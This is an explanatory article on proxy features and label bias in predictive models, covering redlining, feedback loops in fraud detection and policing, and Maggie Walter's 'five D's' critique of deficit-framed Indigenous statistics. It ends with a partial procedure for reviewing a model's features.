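# Proxy features and the five D's of harm in predictive models

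## What proxy features are and why deleting race from a model does not remove it

A predictive model estimates something unknown about a person from what an organisation already knows. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and police forces to decide where to patrol. Discrimination law protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex or disability, and organisations often respond by leaving these characteristics out of the model. This seldom works, because an address, a surname or a benefit history can reveal the same characteristics. Such information is called a proxy feature. Some features also describe a group mainly through its problems. The sociologist Maggie Walter summarised this pattern in statistics on Indigenous people as the "five D's": disparity, deprivation, disadvantage, dysfunction and difference.

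### From facts about a person to a decision

A model's features are the pieces of information it takes as input, such as age, postcode, or months spent on a benefit. The target is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict, such as a missed loan payment or a proven fraud. Training requires past cases in which both the features and the target are known, and an algorithm searches those cases for patterns that connect the two. For a new person, only the features are available, and the model turns them into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the outcome is. The textbook chapter *Classification* compares the ideal score to a lookup table that gives, for each combination of features, the share of people with that combination who had the outcome.

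To turn scores into decisions, the organisation picks a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it. If wrongly flagging someone and wrongly passing over someone are equally bad, the best threshold is one half. It should be higher if wrongly flagging someone is worse. An agency looking for something rare, such as fraud, may have to set it far lower, since otherwise it would flag nobody.

| | Model flags the person | Model does not flag the person |
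|---|---|---|
| **Person has the outcome** | Correct flag | Miss (false negative) |
| **Person does not have the outcome** | Wrong flag (false positive) | Correct pass |

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people without the outcome. The false negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of people with the outcome. Both can differ sharply between groups, which a single accuracy figure would not show. The Stanford MS&E 125 course chapter *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* calculates both rates for COMPAS, a reoffending risk score that judges in Broward County, Florida, used in setting bail. Among defendants who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS rated 42.3% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 22.0% of White defendants. The false negative rate was higher for White defendants, at 49.6%, compared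 with 28.5% for Black defendants.

### Proxy features and proxy targets

A proxy feature indicates membership of a protected group, or of a group with a history of disadvantage, without naming the group. In a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods, a postcode is a proxy for ethnicity. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, gives surnames and occupations as further examples. A proxy feature can also be a legitimate predictor. The length of a person's credit history helps a lender predict repayment, but it also indicates something about age, since a twenty-year-old can't have a thirty-year history.

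Often no single feature reveals the group, but several do so together. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a boys' school that began to admit girls. Neither attendance nor age alone is a good predictor of sex, since many of the school's graduates are now women. Together they can identify men, because every graduate above a certain age is male. Browsing history works the same way on a larger scale. *Classification* notes that visiting Pinterest had a small correlation with being female, far too weak to identify anyone's gender, but a typical browsing history contains many such weak signals, and a model can add them up. A reviewer who checks features one at a time will miss these proxies.

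A model does not necessarily rely on a feature to identify a group just because the feature could reveal it. Weerts and colleagues distinguish proxy capacity, the extent to which group membership can be recovered from a feature, from proxy use, the influence of that feature on the model's predictions. For example, a photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a model trained on photographs may or may not base its output on skin colour.

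The word "proxy" can also describe a model's target, which causes a good deal of confusion. Developers who want to predict crime train models on arrests, because nobody has a full record of crime. Arrest is then a proxy target, which stands in for crime rather than for a group of people. If police patrol poor neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there for the same amount of crime, and the target will contain label bias, meaning error that differs between groups. Removing postcode from the model would not correct the arrest records, and postcode would still reveal ethnicity even if the records were better.

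Proxies and label bias are worse in combination. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) altered the training data in seven standard datasets. They removed members of the disadvantaged group, changed some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Having too few records from the disadvantaged group mattered less than they had expected from the literature, while proxies combined with label bias could do far more harm.

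### Redlining

The best-known proxy for race, a person's neighbourhood, was in use long before machine learning. Redlining is the practice of refusing people credit because of where they live, even when they personally qualify for a loan. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* traces the US government's part in it to the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured mortgages from 1934. The agency could insure only "economically sound" loans. Its staff reasoned that house prices might fall during a 15- or 20-year mortgage in any neighbourhood where Black people lived or might move in, and its 1938 manual warned against the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". The method was data-driven for its time. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* reports that the agency assessed neighbourhoods with block-level information from the census and New Deal relief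 programmes.

The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) finds that the FHA excluded Black homeowners from the start. In Baltimore, it insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940. Many accounts instead blame the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which coloured the lowest-rated districts red on its maps, but the corporation had made 90% of its loans before it began mapping, and it lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

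Officials who redlined deliberately used neighbourhood as a criterion because of who lived there. A predictive model can end up using neighbourhood without anyone intending it, because training gives weight to any feature that helps predict the target, whatever the reason for the connection.

### Why leaving out race does not work

Withholding protected characteristics from a model is called fairness through unawareness. The policy is appealing because anyone can check a list of features for the word "race", and US credit law requires it. But it does not guarantee equal treatment, and for that reason *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, calls it generally insufficient.

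If the recorded target is more common in one group than in another, a sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that difference. When developers delete the group column, training shifts weight to other features that carry the same information. With enough features, the deleted column was already redundant, and *Classification* points out that the new model can make essentially the same predictions as the old one.

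The Stanford chapter illustrates this with 5,000 simulated people, each with a group, an ability to repay, and a proxy (such as a ZIP code) that depends on both. When a model used all three, the two groups' average scores differed by 0.105. When a model used only the proxy, the gap grew to 0.147. Some of that increase must come from losing the information about ability, which was removed along with the group label. If the modellers had dropped only the label, the gap would probably have narrowed. It would not have closed, because the part of the proxy that ability does not explain is group membership plus some noise.

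### Two districts

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and 50 people (5%) in each group commit benefit fraud. The groups differ only in where they live. District 1 has 800 members of A and 200 of B, and the rest live in district 2. Fraud is equally common in both districts, but the benefits agency has inspected district 1 more heavily for years, so it has recorded fraud by 4% of residents there and 2% in district 2.

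| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of group A | 800 | 200 |
| Members of group B | 200 | 800 |
| People who commit fraud | 50 | 50 |
| Fraud cases on file | 40 | 20 |
| Score for each resident | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Result at a threshold of 0.03 | Everyone flagged | Nobody flagged |

The agency trains a model on these files with district as the only feature. The model has no information about groups. It flags all of district 1, which includes 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

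These flags do not help the agency find fraud, since the people flagged are no more likely to commit it than anyone else. Of the 950 honest members of A, 760 live in district 1, so the false positive rate is 80% for A, compared with 20% for B. The model misses 10 of the 50 fraudsters in A and 40 of the 50 in B. The agency cannot see any of this because it can check the model only against its own files. There the model looks rather good, because it catches 40 of the 60 known cases by flagging half the population.

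This happens only when both faults are present. If the two districts were inspected equally, they would show the same rate of fraud, and the model would have no reason to distinguish them. If the two groups were spread evenly across the districts, the flags would still be worthless, but groups A and B would be flagged at the same rate.

### How the results feed the next round

Suppose the agency now inspects everyone the model flags and nobody else, and its inspectors catch every fraud they look into. The new files contain 50 cases of fraud in district 1 and none in district 2. Recorded fraud rises from 3.6% to 4% in group A and falls from 2.4% to 1% in group B, although nobody's behaviour has changed. A model trained on the new files will score district 1 at 0.05 and district 2 at zero. Staff who compare the old model's predictions with the inspection results will conclude that the predictions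 were right.

Real agencies rarely go that far, but they commonly investigate the cases with the highest scores. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, examined this practice for insurers, who learn whether a claim is fraudulent only if they investigate it. In their simulations, an insurer that always picked the most suspicious claims could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud however many claims it investigated. Choosing claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked, appeared to solve the problem, but it means investigators spend some of their time on claims that look innocent.

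*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves mathematically that such loops can occur. It models one officer and two neighbourhoods as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Each day the police draw a ball and send the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, and it never comes to reflect the equal rates. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the neighbourhood with 11%.

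Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If one of two areas with equal crime gets 90% of the patrols, it will produce nine of every ten records, so the police should discard 90% of its records and 10% of the other area's. Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the feedback loop but don't end it. The proof and the remedy both assume that discoveries and reports follow the true crime rate, which Ensign and colleagues concede is doubtful.

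It is less settled whether real systems behave like this. Kristian Lum and William Isaac started the debate in 2016 when they ran the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program that predicts where crime will occur, on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* reports that police following its output would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The Markup (2021) points out that this was a simulation and did not use the predictions PredPol had issued to police. PredPol's founders responded with data from Los Angeles, where arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. That is a weak defence if the analysts used the same skewed records.

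A simulation for Baltimore supports that suspicion. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot maps over 300 simulated days and found feedback in both. PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average, but the researchers warn that its bias grew faster and might overtake that of the maps in a longer run. In some settings the extra patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods. The feedback loop can therefore arise without a sophisticated model, as long as the records depend on where police patrol, and which group it harms has to be established city by city.

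A reviewer therefore has to check which people each feature identifies, alone or combined with other features, and how it portrays them. A model can both expose a group and describe it only by its failings.

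## Where the five D's come from and what each one means

Developers can build features only from information that somebody has already collected. Australian governments have collected a great deal about Indigenous people's unemployment, illness and arrests, and much less about the rest of their lives. Maggie Walter, who is Palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal), described this pattern in a 2016 book chapter, *Data politics and Indigenous representation in Australian statistics*. She typed "Indigenous statistics" into Google, and the first ten results all dealt with social, economic or health inequality. They included Australian Bureau of Statistics pages on homelessness and education, and an Australian Institute of Health and Welfare page on preventable deaths. Walter summarised what she saw as the five D's, and called such statistics "5D data".

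Walter made the argument before the label existed. In *The Politics of the Data* (2010), she held that statistics are never a neutral record, because someone decides which questions to ask, whom to compare with whom, and how to read the answers. In Australia those people were mostly Anglo-Australian and middle class. She did not accuse them of manipulating figures. Drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, she argued that people from similar backgrounds share assumptions they take for common sense, so none of them notices the questions that go unasked. In *The voice of Indigenous data* (2018), an essay for general readers in Griffith Review, she wrote that she had asked in 2004 and again in 2015 how many Indigenous staff worked in the Bureau of Statistics' Indigenous statistics area, and both times the answer was none.

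### Five overlapping terms

Walter lists the five D's without defining each one. The meanings below follow ordinary usage, and the examples come from subjects she discusses.

| Term | Meaning | Example of a statistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Disparity** | A measured gap between the group and other people | Between 2001 and 2006 the unemployment rate fell by 20% among Indigenous people and by about 29% among non-Indigenous people |
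| **Deprivation** | Lack of something that people need | The number of Indigenous people who are homeless |
| **Disadvantage** | A weaker position from which to get on in life | In 2006, 23% of Indigenous people aged 15 and over had finished Year 12, the last year of school |
| **Dysfunction** | Behaviour or family life that looks like failure | Rates of arrest, heavy drinking or absence from school |
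| **Difference** | Departure from a majority that the reader takes as normal | Any table with an "Indigenous" column beside a "non-Indigenous" one |

One number can fit several rows. The Year 12 figure shows disadvantage when it appears alone and disparity when it appears next to the non-Indigenous figure. In a report about parents who keep their children at home, it would suggest dysfunction. Deficit framing means describing a group mainly by its problems or by how far it falls short of another group. It therefore depends on selection and wording as well as on the number.

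Whether a disparity has grown can also depend on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points, so anyone citing one should say which they mean. The Institute of Health and Welfare reported that Indigenous unemployment had fallen from 20% to 16%, a proportional decline similar to that of other Australians. Walter objected that the non-Indigenous rate had fallen proportionally faster, by 29%, and concluded that the gap had grown. It had grown as a ratio, but it narrowed in percentage points if non-Indigenous unemployment started below about 14%, because a 29% fall from 14% is about four points, the same as the Indigenous fall.

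Walter also wanted context included when it made the numbers look worse. The same Institute report showed the share of Indigenous people with Year 12 rising from 20% to 23% in five years. She pointed out that the Indigenous population is much younger than the rest of Australia, with a far larger share of people at the age when students finish school, so its completion rate should have risen faster than the non-Indigenous rate, but it had not.

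### What the statistics leave out

Walter says that outside the five D's, researchers find themselves in a "data desert", and she gives housework as an example. Ting, Perales and Baxter found signs that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander women did less housework than other Australian-born women, and that Indigenous couples shared it more equally. But they could not rely on the result because HILDA, the large national household survey they used, included too few Indigenous people, and no other dataset was suitable.

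In 2001, its first year, HILDA had 259 Indigenous respondents out of about 14,000. Even with ideal random sampling, a percentage calculated from 259 people is uncertain by about six points either way. If only 60 of them were women living with a partner, a percentage for those women would be uncertain by about 13 points. The usual remedy is to recruit extra people from the small group. Walter asks why a government that thought this information important enough to fund an expensive national survey did not want a usable Indigenous sample.

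The gaps cause practical problems. At a 2017 symposium in Melbourne, speakers from Bourke, Broome and other communities described local programmes they had set up. All of them complained that they lacked the data to plan, justify or evaluate this work, and many had resorted to collecting their own. Walter calls this the Indigenous data paradox because there is too much data about Indigenous people but almost none for them or by them.

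What an agency measures also limits the policies it can consider. The Griffith Review essay uses school attendance as an example. If officials record only which Aboriginal children miss school, their files will show differences only between children and families, and any remedy will target them. Officials would also need to know about the school's resources, how its teachers relate to Aboriginal families, and whether earlier policies had worked.

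Some evidence suggests that such questions would change the answer. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, a 2026 profile of Walter, describes her team's analysis of the Longitudinal Study of Indigenous Children, which follows more than 1,200 children. Poverty, family structure and similar factors explained only 5% of the variation in the children's wellbeing. When the team added questions about safety, bullying and the school environment, the figure rose above 50%. Adding variables always raises the figure a little, but in a sample this large, a few dozen irrelevant questions would add only a few points. A more serious concern is that some of the increase may be circular, because a wellbeing score may partly measure whether a child is bullied or feels unsafe. The profile does not give enough detail to settle this.

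A predictive model inherits these gaps. Te Pūnaha Matatini (2025), a New Zealand research centre, gives the example of an algorithm that flags a child as "at risk" from socioeconomic indicators but does not account for protective factors such as strong cultural connections. Linking more government databases may not help. Walter warns that if health, school, justice and welfare files all record problems, linking them produces a longer list of problems, however sophisticated the analysis.

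### From deficit data to "problematic people"

Walter's chapter also describes the habit of seeing in such figures that Indigenous people are worse off and concluding that their own behaviour and choices are the reason. She calls this the "deficit data/problematic people correlation", or DD/PP correlation, though it is not a statistical coefficient. Walter accepts that race and inequality go together in Australia, but she disputes the direction of the relationship. In her view, colonisation produced the inequality, and the behaviour that others blame is one of its results.

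Among academic works, Walter mainly criticizes *Arresting Incarceration*, a 2014 book by the criminologist Don Weatherburn on why Australia imprisons so many Indigenous people. She says he attributes the high rate mainly to offending, and the offending to poor parenting, school failure, unemployment and drug and alcohol abuse. She argues that he mistakes correlation for causation, because offending and unemployment both belong to "the same landscape of inequality".

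The two positions may be closer than they appear. Unemployment could lead some people into crime and also be a consequence of dispossession, in which case each author is right about part of the cause. They would still disagree about where governments should intervene. Correlations among arrest, schooling and employment records cannot resolve that disagreement, because the records contain almost nothing about how police, schools and employers behave.

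Walter sees the DD/PP correlation in government policy. In 2014 the premier of Western Australia, Colin Barnett, defended plans to close remote Aboriginal communities by pointing to violence and suicide, which affected only some of those communities. Her other example is the Northern Territory Emergency Response, the federal intervention in Aboriginal communities that began in 2007. In both cases, she argues, deficit figures let governments present coercion as help for people who could not help themselves.

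Walter also looked for an effect on public opinion, using a 2007 national survey of about 2,700 people. Among non-Indigenous respondents, 58% disagreed that Aboriginal people now receive equal treatment, but only 45% supported extra government assistance. About 46% knew no Aboriginal person, and 9% mixed with Aboriginal people regularly. After allowing for age, education, occupation and other characteristics, she found no significant link between contact with Aboriginal people and respondents' attitudes. She infers that people form their views from public discussion, which draws on 5D data. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the survey did not measure what respondents had read or heard. All the factors in her analysis together explained only about 11% of the variation in attitudes.

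In her own research in Darwin, she and her colleagues asked Aboriginal people for their views of Australian society and their place in it. Working with Larrakia Nation, which represents the area's traditional owners, they interviewed 40 people and then surveyed more than 400. Most respondents, whatever their income or education, reported routine hostile encounters with non-Indigenous residents. Conventional statistics would have recorded the respondents' incomes but not these encounters.

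### BADDR and other versions of the list

By 2018 Walter had added a second list, BADDR, which stands for blaming, aggregate, decontextualised, deficit and restricted. According to the Griffith Review essay, blaming data measure Indigenous people against a "normal" Australian. Aggregate data cover a whole state or the whole country, which implies that Indigenous peoples with separate histories and cultures are all alike. Decontextualised data describe individuals and families apart from their surroundings. Deficit data capture problems that matter to governments, and restricted data are available only to government agencies.

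The five D's concern what the statistics are about, while BADDR also covers how agencies compile them and who may use them. For example, favorable health figures don't help a town plan a clinic if they cover only the state as a whole or if officials won't release them.

The wording of both lists varies. *Fundamental Principles for Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Bruns, 2024), which contains notes on a talk Walter gave in November 2024, lists "deficit" instead of "deprivation" among the five D's and "reductive" instead of "restricted" for the last letter of BADDR. Since these are a listener's notes, the published lists are safer to cite. The substitutions change the meaning. Deprivation is something that happens to people, such as lacking a home, whereas deficit is a way of describing them. Dropping "restricted" removes the only item in BADDR about access.

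Dehumanisation is sometimes included among the D's, but it is in neither of Walter's published lists. *Māori algorithmic sovereignty* (Brown, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) sets out principles for algorithms that affect Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, and these don't include dehumanisation either. The closest item is a requirement to uphold the *mana* (respect) and dignity of Māori individuals and communities.

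Psychologists have also studied dehumanisation, and in 2006 Nick Haslam distinguished two forms of it. One likens people to animals by denying them reason and self-control, and the other likens them to machines or objects by denying them feeling and individuality. Image-tagging systems that confuse people with animals portray them in the first way. An agency that treats a person only as a carrier of risk comes closer to the second.

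Deficit framing can lead to dehumanisation, but each fault can occur without the other. A charity's appeal may describe a family only in terms of its hardships and still present its members as people with feelings and plans. An employer can treat well-paid, healthy staff as interchangeable. A reviewer who adds dehumanisation to the list is adding a new question and should not attribute it to Walter.

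### How the five D's compare with a general list of harms

Walter's list was a critique of official statistics, so it covers little of what happens when an organisation acts on a prediction. *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) provides a broader classification. It sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, into five types.

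| Type of harm | What it covers | Do the five D's catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Representational** | Portrayals that place some social groups below others | Often, if the portrayal concerns a group's problems |
| **Allocative** | Loss of opportunities, money or services | No, although deficit framing may contribute to it |
| **Quality of service** | Systems that work less well for some groups | No |
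| **Interpersonal** | Damage to privacy, wellbeing, autonomy or relationships | Only in part, such as damage to reputation |
| **Social system** | Wider damage to culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Only in part, such as false beliefs about a group |

The representational type goes beyond the five D's. Its subtypes include stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating groups, treating social categories as natural, and classifying people without letting them identify themselves. Software labelling a non-binary person as a man is an example of the last subtype, and it doesn't imply that anything is wrong with that person's life. For demeaning, Shelby and colleagues use the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's idea of "controlling images", meaning images and language that help keep a group in a lower position. In one of their examples, searches for first names common among Black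 people brought up a greater share of online adverts containing the word "arrest" than searches for names common among White people.

Walter's list is better at catching harm from accurate information. Each statistic on Indigenous health, schooling and crime might be correct, relevant and respectfully worded, and so pass a check for stereotypes. The harm comes from the collection as a whole, which repeatedly presents a people as a problem and rarely as anything else. Shelby and colleagues come close when they note that a group can be both over-exposed and under-exposed, but their classification starts with what a system does, while Walter starts earlier, when someone decides what to ask. Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that the research they reviewed mostly reflects Eurocentric views.

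The two approaches overlap when a portrayal affects a decision. Shelby and colleagues write that representations shape how models distribute resources. If an agency's files describe one group through its debts, absences and arrests, a model trained on those files has little else to use when it scores that group's members for a service. The portrayal is a representational harm, and wrongly refusing someone the service because of it is an allocative harm.

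### Control over the data

Since 2016, most work that builds on Walter's critique has concerned who controls data. Indigenous data sovereignty is "the right of Indigenous Peoples to exercise ownership over Indigenous Data", in the definition that the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia reproduces. That ownership covers every stage from creating data to reusing them. Indigenous data governance is the set of rules and institutions through which people exercise the right.

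An early version came from Canada, where in 1995 First Nations demanded control of the data as a condition of a government health survey on reserves. This led to a model called OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession), and Statistics Canada changed some of its practices in response.

The wider movement began at a 2015 workshop of Indigenous scholars from Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Walter (2026) reports in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty in Australia* that the idea now features in strategies across Australian government agencies. A 2024 framework contains instructions for departments on the Indigenous data they hold, and the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, has recommended a Bureau of Indigenous Data. Walter also warns of attempts to co-opt the movement's principles. Her newest concern, as of July 2026, is that organisations are feeding data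 about Indigenous people into predictive models and automated decisions, largely without Indigenous input.

The case for Indigenous control rests on Walter's explanation that questions reflect the people who ask them, so different people will ask different questions. The children's study, which a mainly Indigenous committee oversees, offers some support. Walter reports that its central question is how Indigenous children grow up strong, rather than how poorly they do compared with other children. One study cannot show that Indigenous control always has this effect, but it shows that a government-funded survey can be designed this way.

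Research on Māori has extended the idea from statistics to algorithms. Brown and colleagues propose that algorithms that use Māori data or are applied to Māori should be subject to Māori laws and governance. Under their framework, reviewers first test whether a system's results are biased. If so, they examine its purpose, inputs, outputs and management, asking, for example, whether Māori consented to the use of their data and whether the purpose upholds their dignity. After changing the system, they measure the bias again. *Assessing Indigenous Sovereignty in Operationalized Algorithmic Systems* (Brown, Rickus-Graham and Ritchie, 2025) describes using the framework on New Zealand government algorithms, but the conference abstract gives no findings.

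Other Māori work shows why individual consent and privacy are not enough. *Māori Perspectives on Trust and Automated Decision-Making* (West, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) discusses a police programme that tests wastewater for methamphetamine and other drugs. The samples cannot identify any individual, so the programme complies with privacy law, but it can still label a whole community as having a drug problem. The experts West and colleagues consulted also noticed deficit framing in the discussion of trust. A government that asks why Māori do not trust its algorithms can easily treat distrust as a failing of Māori, when they may have good reasons for it.

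Iwi (tribal) leaders have since drawn up safeguards for AI. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* reports that these include regular checks for bias and the ability to change or leave a system if prejudice and stereotyping emerge.

### Why disparity figures are still needed

The main objection to Walter's critique is that disadvantaged groups need statistics on disadvantage. Without these statistics, a community cannot show that it receives less than its share of funding, and a person who suspects discrimination cannot show a pattern. Researchers found the unequal error rates of the COMPAS reoffending score, for example, only because they could compare Black and White defendants.

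Australian history supports the objection. Until a referendum in 1967, the constitution excluded Aboriginal people from official population totals. Officials counted them but then removed them from the census figures. Walter herself notes one result, that states with larger Aboriginal populations could not include them when claiming a share of national resources.

She largely accepts the point. In 2010 she called comparison "valid and necessary" and objected only to making it the default way to present Indigenous data. In 2016 she wrote that she did not question the need to keep collecting figures on disparities, and that the problem was the lack of other kinds of data. The Academy's 2026 profile describes the goal as better numbers rather than fewer. Some of the research she commends also relies on disparity, such as a study that showed the government had chronically underspent on the education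 of children in Wadeye, a remote Northern Territory community.

This answers the objection to the extent that agencies can collect both kinds of data. But others can still use figures that a community needs against it. A community can use a statistic on school absence to support a claim for more teachers, for example, and someone else can use it to blame parents. Walter's closest answer to this is Indigenous control over how others interpret and reuse the data, but that control is hard to enforce once an agency has published a figure.

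## How to review a model's features for harmful framings

Walter wrote about published statistics, so a reviewer has to turn the five D's into questions before applying them to a model. The reviewer lists every feature, asks what each one implies about the person it describes, and records who made each judgement and their reasons. Members of the affected group either make the judgements or check them.

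No published fairness audit appears to have applied the five D's, or a list that includes dehumanisation, to a model's features by name. Research on related questions is also scarce. The scoping review *Who is analysing what?* found no empirical research on Indigenous Australians and predictive risk models in child protection, although developers have built such models for Australian agencies.

Two papers come fairly close to reviewing a model's features for harmful framings. *Prioritizing indigenous health equity in health registers* collected survey and web material about health registers and excluded anything that blamed disparities on Māori or Indigenous people or their culture. It screened source material rather than a model's features. *The promise and peril of AI for disability health equity* compared models with theories of disability justice. Most of the models used medical or functional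 measures of disability, such as mobility, and rarely included social participation, autonomy or barriers in people's surroundings.

A reviewer can borrow several steps from two published frameworks, one Māori and one from the United States, but has to infer the rest from Walter's critique.

### Māori algorithmic sovereignty

The Māori framework, by Brown and colleagues, treats an algorithm as a system of people, data and computation, all of which reviewers should examine. It defines colonising bias as prejudice or injustice against an Indigenous group that stems from colonisation and leads to negative outcomes for that group. The bias is nested when it occurs within an algorithm or results from the algorithm's outcomes. For example, police show colonising bias if they stop Māori more often because of attitudes that date from colonisation. If developers then train a reoffending score on the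 resulting convictions, the score has nested colonising bias.

To establish colonising bias, a reviewer needs evidence of both a gap in scores and how the gap arose, because the definition includes a cause. Error rates cannot show how the gap arose.

The framework has six principles. Brown and colleagues use them to write questions about each part of a system, including its inputs.

| Principle | Main idea | Sample question about inputs |
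|---|---|---|
| **Rangatiratanga** (authority) | Māori control how algorithms are developed and used | What control do Māori have over which inputs are open or restricted? |
| **Whakapapa** (relationships) | The origins and uses of data are clear, and the benefits last | Do the inputs fit the purposes of the algorithm, including Māori purposes? |
| **Whanaungatanga** (obligations) | Developers answer to the people affected, who can challenge results | Who is responsible for protecting Māori data? |
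| **Kotahitanga** (collective benefit) | Māori share in the benefits and in the work | How will people build the skills to protect the inputs? |
| **Manaakitanga** (reciprocity) | Algorithms respect dignity, privacy and consent | Have the right Māori communities consented to this use of their data? |
| **Kaitiakitanga** (guardianship) | Māori ethics and protocols guide access and protection | Are there protocols to keep the inputs secure? |

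None of these sample questions is about what a feature implies about a person. The framework's questions about dignity concern the system's purpose and outputs, but asking them of each feature is a modest extension. A review of framing also should not wait for a failed bias test, as the framework's review does, because a feature can demean people even when the model's error rates are equal across groups.

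Brown and colleagues advise reviewers to write new questions for each system. They had tried a more fixed list, which worked well for some algorithms but was much harder to use on others. The drawback is that two teams reviewing the same model may ask different questions.

In an April 2024 webinar, Brown and colleagues described trying the framework on a New Zealand model that predicts how long young people will spend on a benefit. They assessed every component using questions based on every principle, read the technical specifications, analysed the underlying data and held discussions. They did not present their findings, so it is not known whether the questions led anyone to change a feature.

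### Indigenous statistical spaces

The US framework is more detailed about choosing features. *A Guide to Constructing Indigenous Statistical Spaces for Prevention Science Research* (Quiroz de la Sierra, 2026) sets out 16 steps for researchers who use AI to study problems such as suicide and addiction. An Indigenous statistical space is a research setting in which the researcher's position, the theory and the statistical method all fit Indigenous governance and the community's priorities. The idea comes from a 2013 book that Walter wrote with Chris Andersen.

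The guide identifies three challenges for AI:

- Epistemological misalignment means that biomedical theories of risk overshadow Indigenous ideas about health. A suicide model may include diagnoses but nothing about cultural identity or ties between generations.
- Technical limitations arise because health records mostly describe individual patients in clinical terms and omit other useful predictors. A model can also lose accuracy when people in a new population differ from those in its training data, which statisticians call dataset shift.
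- Ethical concerns arise when developers design, test and deploy models without Indigenous oversight.

Quiroz de la Sierra illustrates the steps with a study of suicidal thoughts among Indigenous high-school students in California. Members of a youth programme at a Native American health centre in Sacramento reviewed all the variables in a state survey and chose 17 they thought relevant. They sorted these into five areas of life and noted what the survey lacked, such as relationships with land. The researchers then applied lasso regression, which discards the features that add least to a prediction, to answers from 2,609 students, and it kept ten of the 17.

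The resulting model had an AUC of 0.87. This means that a randomly chosen student who had seriously considered suicide has an 87% chance of receiving a higher score than a randomly chosen student who had not, compared with 50% if the scores were random.

The young people also influenced how the researchers read the results. One of the ten features was whether a student ate breakfast, which the team interpreted as a sign of economic stability rather than a personal habit. The group discussed which errors were more acceptable and preferred false positives because the aim was to connect students to care early. A group that faced investigation instead of care might well prefer false negatives.

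Most of the ten features still describe problems, including depressive symptoms, bullying at school, and alcohol and cannabis use. Community members can choose only from what a survey contains, and this one had little about culture or land. Quiroz de la Sierra does not claim that the approach makes models more accurate, and the case study does not compare its model with one whose features were chosen in the usual way. The case study does show that young people can select features for a technically sound model, and that a team can record what is missing.

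### Do models perform worse for Indigenous people?

Quiroz de la Sierra cites several studies as evidence that conventional models can underperform for Indigenous people. One of them, *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (2024), provides mixed evidence. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues tested two published models on records from an Indian Health Service unit in the southwestern United States, with the approval of the White Mountain Apache Tribe. The records covered 16,835 adults from 2017 to 2021, and the main analysis used about 331,600 visits by 13,761 of them, 94% of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native.

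| Tool | AUC for a suicide attempt within 90 days | Flagged visits per visit followed by an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing screening** | 0.66 | 39 |
| **Vanderbilt University model** | 0.68 | 172 |
| **Mental Health Research Network model** | 0.81 | 50 |

The last column compares the tools at the point where each flags about 37% of the visits that preceded an attempt, the same share as the existing screening. At that point the better model was no more efficient than screening. Its advantage was that staff could lower the threshold to flag more of these visits. Before the researchers adjusted them, both models were also poorly calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks did not match how often attempts occurred.

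One model transferred well and the other barely improved on screening. The study had no non-Indigenous comparison group at the same hospital, so it cannot separate the effect of the population from that of local record-keeping. Haroz and colleagues suspect that record-keeping explains the difference. The Vanderbilt model relied heavily on counts of administrative and billing codes, while the other used fewer features, chosen for their known links to suicide.

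Body mass index ranked third in importance in the original Vanderbilt data and 810th in the new data, and age fell from first to twelfth. A developer who defends a feature because it predicts well should therefore show that it does so for the people under review.

### The procedure

1. List every feature with its exact wording, its possible values, the agency that collected it and what happens when it is missing. Do the same for the target. This step follows the documentation requirements in both frameworks. Including the target matters because developers may choose it for convenience, as *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports of a Latin American child-alert model.

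2. Ask what each feature implies about the person. Does it record something they did, something that happened to them, or something an agency did? Could a high value have an innocent explanation? Can the person ever change it? Which of the five D's does it express, if any? If the reviewers also want to cover dehumanisation, they should ask separately whether the feature treats someone only as a carrier of risk. These questions are inferred from Walter's critique and the research on dehumanisation.

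3. Write down the best defence of the feature and the evidence for it. This step is also inferred. Without it, a review can easily become a search for unpleasant words.

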